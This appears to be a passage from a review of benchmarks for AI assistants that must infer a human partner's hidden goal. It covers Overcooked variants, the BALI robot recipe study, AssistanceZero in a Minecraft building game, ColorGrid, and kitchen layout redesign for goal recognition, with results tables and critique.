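Fifteen people tried the trained model in a household task where players look for objects, not in the kitchen. They rated it higher than the untrained model for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. A version trained only for efficiency also finished the task sooner than the untrained model, but participants described it as efficient and cold.

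### A recipe the robot has to find out

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a kitchen separate from Overcooked, with no list of orders or timer. A person decides what to cook and gives the robot only a vague description, such as something sweet and healthy. The two then take turns, and the robot must work out the recipe from the person's words and actions. It can also ask questions.

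Their method is called BALI, for Bidirectional Action-Language Inference. At each of its turns, the robot goes through these steps:

1. A language model summarises the conversation and the actions so far in a single sentence.
2. The model proposes recipes that fit and scores each one. It can add or drop recipes as the person continues, so the robot doesn't need a list in advance.
3. If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks a question and updates its beliefs with the answer.
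4. The robot looks a few steps ahead and picks the most useful action. An action's value is a weighted sum of how well it fits every plausible recipe and every stated preference.

The rule for asking uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty mentioned earlier. The robot asks when

H(g) > C(t) log n,

where H(g) is the entropy of its belief over recipes, n is the number of plausible recipes and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose there are four plausible recipes, and the robot gives one a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its entropy is then 68 per cent of the maximum for four recipes, so it asks if C(t) is below 0.68. It picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most, for example whether the dish should be warm or chilled when the options are oatmeal and a parfait.

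Ghose and colleagues describe this as asking only when the expected information is worth the interruption. But the rule depends on how uncertain the robot is, not on whether the answer would change its next action. A robot unsure whether to use red or white pasta sauce might ask before the water has boiled, when it could fetch the pasta first. The robot in Shah's pie example waits to ask until the answer would affect what it does next.

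The main test was a simulation with 30 recipes of six types: pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie and parfait. The researchers drew up 50 food preferences and formed every pair that suited at least one recipe in common. This gave 967 runs, in each of which the simulated person wanted one recipe that fitted both preferences. In the "open" case, the robot did not know the 30 recipes. The mistakes in the table are steps that the recipe did not need:

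| Method, open case | Mistakes per run | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (small) | 13.1 | 56% |
| Language model alone (large) | 11.4 | 45% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| GOOD, which uses only dialogue | 13.4 | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions (small model) | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions (large model) | 3.1 | 79% |

Without questions, BALI's top guess was right about as often as GOOD's, but BALI made far fewer mistakes. This is probably in part because the right recipe was among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GOOD. BALI favours actions that suit several plausible recipes, so it can be useful before it has identified the right one. Its top guess was right considerably more often when it could ask questions, and it asked an average of about two in a recipe of around 23 steps.

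The paper's claim about how early the robot settles on a recipe is doubtful. The paper reports that, with questions, BALI's last wrong guess came within the first 6 to 7 per cent of a run. Its top guess should then have been right at least 93 per cent of the time, but the reported figure is at most 79 per cent. The reduction in mistakes doesn't depend on these figures.

The researchers also ran a "closed" case, in which the robot had the list of 30 recipes. BALI made 1.6 mistakes per run when it could ask questions. When it also had thousands of example action sequences for each recipe, it made none and guessed correctly 95 per cent of the time. Oddly, the list alone lowered the accuracy of the small model's top guess from 75 to 64 per cent. This may be because a free-text guess is easier to count as correct than an exact choice from 30 similar recipes.

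The robot in the simulation is the assistant in an assistance game. Unlike the kitchens where an agent infers recipes from movement and ingredients, this one also gives the robot words, which are deliberately too vague to identify the recipe. The task is "open-ended" only in terms of what the robot knows, since the simulated person always wanted one of the same 30 recipes. That person also never made a mistake or changed their mind, which makes their actions much easier to interpret than a real cook's.

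Ghose and colleagues also tried the method on a robot arm with three members of their research group who had not worked on the project. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step. One participant asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, and the robot began blending before they had fetched all the ingredients. Another wanted "something healthy", and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. It then helped make a salad, though the participant marked one of its steps as a mistake. The participants named their recipe only at the end and decided for themselves which of the robot's actions did not belong in it.

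## Which of these kitchens test assistance

Ghose and colleagues built a robot that had to find out what its partner wanted to eat, but its kitchen is unrelated to Overcooked. Many of the Overcooked kitchens also hide something from the assistant, such as a taste, a recipe or a personality. Whether they test assistance depends on what the assistant doesn't know and how the researchers score the results.

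### Five conditions

A kitchen tests whether an assistant can help a person whose goal it does not know if it meets five conditions:

1. The assistant cannot see the reward parameter θ, or read it off the points during play.
2. The prior over goals is broad enough for a wrong guess to cost something.
3. What the human does or says is evidence about the goal.
4. The score is the human's own reward.
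5. The partners and goals in the test are new to the assistant.

An assistance game, by definition, hides the human's goal, θ, from the assistant and scores the assistant on the human's reward. An assistant that sees θ doesn't have to work out what the human wants. If the assistant is scored on something other than the human's reward, it can understand the human perfectly and still have no reason to give them what they want. Researchers may use θ to supervise training, as long as the assistant has to play without seeing it.

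Kitchens differ in how many points a wrong guess loses and how much watching the human helps. One way to measure both is to compare the scores of an assistant that knows the goal, one that watches the human, and one that acts on the prior alone. In the earlier two-dish example with even odds, the assistant acting on the prior scores 100 points less than the one that knows the goal, and watching recovers 62 of those points. If knowing the goal doesn't raise the score, a high score can't show that the assistant understood the human. Even when it does, a perfect reasoner does no better than a guesser if watching recovers none of the points.

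The test should use new partners, because an assistant can otherwise pass with a routine or private code that works only with its training partner, as the self-play pairs in OvercookedV2 did. The goals should also be new, because an assistant that has practised every possible dish only has to recognise which one is wanted, and people often want things that nobody listed in advance.

### The kitchens compared

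In the table, a partner's private taste or personality counts as the goal. This is generous, because the shared score often doesn't depend on it.

| Kitchen | Goal unseen | Wrong guess costs | Behaviour is evidence | Score is the human's reward | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | No | No | No | Yes | Partners |
| Hidden-utility self-play | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partners |
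| Partner with a favourite recipe (PACE) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partners |
| Partners that adapt (NestRL) | No | No | No | Yes | Partners |
| OvercookedV2 | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partners |
| Empowerment assistant | Yes | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Chat with visible orders | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partners and requests |
| Collab-Overcooked | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Recipes |
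| CollabBench | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partners |

In the original game, the score is the human's reward because the researchers tell people to pursue it. Participants in *CooT* (2025), for example, learn from the instructions that the restaurant serves onion soup and that their goal is to serve as many orders as they can. NestRL's row is identical, although its kitchens have several recipes. Biswas and colleagues ask the players to serve any one of the listed dishes as quickly as possible, so the longer menu adds ways to succeed without giving either player a different goal. The agent in the larger kitchen cannot see which dishes its partner is able to make.

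When an agent trained with hidden-utility self-play misjudges a partner who keeps cooking tomatoes, the score drops sharply in Distant Tomato but much less in Many Orders. The larger problem is that the final agent trains on the points for soups, not on the partner's reward. The volunteers' rankings in the study by Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring what people wanted, but nobody trained the agent on them. The agent had not trained with the scripted partners used in testing, though it had trained with other partners that liked tomatoes.

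In PACE's kitchen, an assistant that doesn't know its partner's recipe scores much lower, but it can recover about half the loss by watching the partner. The score only partly reflects the partner's reward, because it would count any listed dish that the partner agreed to serve. The test used new partners but no new recipes.

OvercookedV2 is rated "mostly" for the unseen goal because some layouts show whether a delivery was correct, and when there are two recipes, that reveals which one to make next. A wrong guess hurts the score in the layouts built as coordination challenges, but not in every layout. *OvercookedV2* describes a two-room layout in which one player has the ingredients, plates, recipe indicator and delivery station, and the other has only the pot. The player with the pot can cook whatever arrives without learning the recipe.

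The evidence in OvercookedV2 is only partly reliable, because a stranger can interpret an onion in the pot but not one on the counter. The order comes from the environment, but the score still counts as the informed player's reward because both players earn points only for the dish that this player knows about.

The empowerment assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has the goal hidden most strictly, since it never received the reward, even in training. But there was only one soup to make, so the assistant didn't need to use the simulated human's actions to tell one goal from another. The score measured success at what that human was trying to do, and the assistant was trained and tested with the same simulated human.

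Liu and colleagues' chat kitchen has so many doubtful entries because its two main tests meet different conditions. In the scored games, the agent could read the orders, while the command test judged it on requests it could not know in advance. *DPMT* (2025), a later study in the same kitchen, again scored performance by the points for orders.

In Collab-Overcooked, one agent doesn't know the recipe, but its partner's requests have to name the exact actions, so the agent can help without guessing the dish. The recipes are new in the sense that the language models get no practice with them, but the partner is another language-model agent.

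CollabBench hides the partner's personality from the assistant. Access to that personality and the grading principles raised the assistant's grades much more than its game score, and neither measure is the partner's own reward. The grading model receives the partner's profile and instructions to judge the quality of the interaction and "NOT task completion", so its grade is a third party's opinion of what such a person would appreciate.

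Some recent kitchen benchmarks for language models give the model no partner to understand. In *DuoCook* (2026), a single model controls both cooks, so neither cook can have a goal that the other doesn't know. The paper mentions another benchmark, CookBench, in which the agent must recognise a customer's intention as well as prepare the food.

PACE's kitchen and the Demo Cook layouts of OvercookedV2 come closest to testing assistance, but neither tests the assistant on a goal it has not practised. The robot study by Ghose and colleagues does, at least when the robot has no list of recipes. It also meets the other conditions, mostly with a simulated person.

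### The same building task with and without the plan

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game, by Laidlaw and colleagues, shows more directly what changes when the assistant can't see the goal. Its world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player has more than 20,000 actions for moving, placing blocks and breaking them, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Both players gain a point when either brings the building one block closer to the plan and lose a point when either takes it further away.

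The plans come from houses that people built in Minecraft for an earlier project, and the team kept separate sets of them for training and testing. The game meets all five conditions. As in OvercookedV2, someone else sets the goal, since participants were told which house to build.

A PPO agent that could see the plan and worked alone finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes and 99 per cent in ten. Human players working alone finished 25 and 80 per cent in the same times. But a PPO agent with a recurrent network contributed 0.0 per cent as an assistant when it could not see which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses its partner was building.

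The two tasks differ in more than the hidden plan, because the assistant's reward also depended on what its partner did. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to remove this noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. This change and a network without memory together raised the assistant's share to 3.5 per cent, and an extra incentive for placing correct blocks raised it to 7.2. So the partner's effect on the reward probably explains only a small part of the failure. The researchers also warn that the altered reward could be dangerous, since an assistant might stop the human from building to do the work itself.

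The expected reward for placing a single block shows why PPO gets stuck. Suppose the assistant puts stone in an empty cell, and the plan has stone there with probability p. The placement earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant has almost no idea where anything goes, so nearly everything it builds loses points. It soon learns to stop building, and then it gets little further feedback about which blocks would have been right.

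AssistanceZero avoids this by learning to predict the plan as a task in its own right. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, and it works as follows:

1. A network with memory reads the history of the game. For every cell, it estimates the probability of each block type in the plan. It also predicts the human's next action.
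2. The search tries out sequences of the assistant's actions. It fills in the human's moves from the network's predictions and calculates the expected points from the estimated plan.
3. Two further outputs of the network suggest actions for the search to try and estimate the points still to come. Training brings the suggestions closer to the actions that the search preferred.
4. Training also compares the network's predictions with the true plan and with what the human actually did.

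The comparison with the true plan gives the network a correct answer for every cell, even in games where the assistant built nothing. By the time the assistant decides whether to place a block, it no longer has to learn the risk of guessing from lost points alone. This is how AssistanceZero reached the 27.0 per cent share mentioned earlier and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. The share of the house that the pair completed rose from about 71 to 80 per cent.

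Switching off the search during the test made no difference, so its benefit came from training. In a separate comparison, removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's share from 25 per cent to about zero, which is good evidence that the assistant was using its partner's earlier actions. Adding plan prediction to PPO as an extra training task didn't help. The best PPO assistant with that task contributed 2.8 per cent, less than the best one without it, so an assistant apparently also needs a way to plan with its predictions.

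The team then tested an AssistanceZero assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house in four ways, in random order: alone, with this assistant, with a network trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating network 1.7 and the expert 4.0.

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it broke the others. An agent that knows the plan would never need to respond to such corrections, and the original kitchen gives an agent no chance to learn how.

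### A goal that changes during the game

*ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) lists Overcooked among the environments without hidden goals and offers a simpler environment that has one. Two agents move on a 32 by 32 grid, where a tenth of the cells hold blocks in three colours. One colour is the goal. Both agents gain a point for each block collected in that colour and lose a point for each block collected in another. The leader, which stands in for the human, always knows the goal colour. In the version that tests assistance, the follower has to infer it from the leader's movements.

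The goal colour changes with a probability of about 2 per cent at each timestep, or once every 48 timesteps on average, so evidence about the goal goes out of date. If the leader never makes a mistake, the colour it last collected is more likely than not to still be the goal until about 43 timesteps later. Goal blocks are common enough that the leader should usually collect another one well before then.

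Risukhin and colleagues trained followers with independent PPO, a version in which each agent learns separately. The leader was an expert that had finished learning. They varied the points for a correct block, which changed what a follower could expect from collecting blocks at random:

| Points for the goal colour | Points for a wrong colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
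|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | To collect the goal colour often, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

In the first and last cases, the follower learned a fixed habit unrelated to what the leader wanted. A simple program that noted the colour of the leader's last block and used a standard search method to find a path to another block of the same colour clearly outscored all three. So the leader's behaviour contained enough evidence, but the trained followers did not learn to use it. Each trained result comes from a single run, so the exact scores are less reliable than the contrast in behaviour.

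The follower in the bottom row failed in the same way as the PPO assistant in the building game. Penalizing wrong guesses in a kitchen or grid can separate helpful assistants from lucky ones, but an untrained assistant can also learn from the penalty to do nothing. A poor score may therefore reflect the training method more than the difficulty of inferring the partner's goal.

Introducing the penalty gradually didn't solve this for followers that couldn't see the goal. They explored at first, then stopped collecting blocks as the penalty rose. Followers that had first trained with the goal visible did better than those that started from scratch.

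ColorGrid meets the first four conditions but has only three goals, all of which appear in the follower's training. The experiments also used the same trained leader throughout and did not include people.

### Kitchens that reveal the recipe sooner

An assistant can only use evidence that arrives in time, and the timing depends partly on the kitchen's layout. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, changed the layout of Overcooked-AI so that an observer could tell sooner which soup a cook was making. Their version has one cook making one of two soups, such as one with an onion and two tomatoes, and the observer does not know which.

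Worst-case distinctiveness is the largest number of steps a cook can take before revealing the goal. Suppose a cook makes either onion soup or tomato soup, and both ingredients are three steps to the left. The first three steps are the same for both soups, so the worst-case distinctiveness is at least three. If the tomatoes are on the right instead, the first step reveals which soup it is, and the worst-case distinctiveness is zero.

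Calculating this number requires solving the cook's planning problem once for each recipe, which is slow when there are many possible layouts. Kasumba and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from a picture-like encoding of the kitchen. A search then uses the network to choose one change at a time. It may move any object, including counters and pots, as long as the cook can still reach everything. In six-by-six kitchens, this was faster and worked better than repeatedly making whichever single change seemed best.

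The kitchen experiments assume that the cook always acts optimally, so one step in a different direction is enough to identify the soup. People are less consistent. The researchers asked 200 people to walk to a given square in a simpler grid world without cooking. A model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted 71 per cent of their moves in the test data, while a network trained on human moves predicted 84 per cent.

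Another 200 people walked through grids that the researchers had redesigned in different ways. A program using Bayes' rule could infer people's destinations most easily in the grids designed with the network trained on human moves. The team did not repeat this test in Overcooked-AI, so it is unclear how well a redesigned kitchen would reveal a human cook's recipe.

The measure could still help designers of assistance tests, because it quantifies how long an assistant may have to wait before the human's behaviour becomes informative. But the observer in the study only recognises the recipe. There is no second cook to fetch an onion or start another pot, so recognising the soup earlier doesn't get it served sooner.
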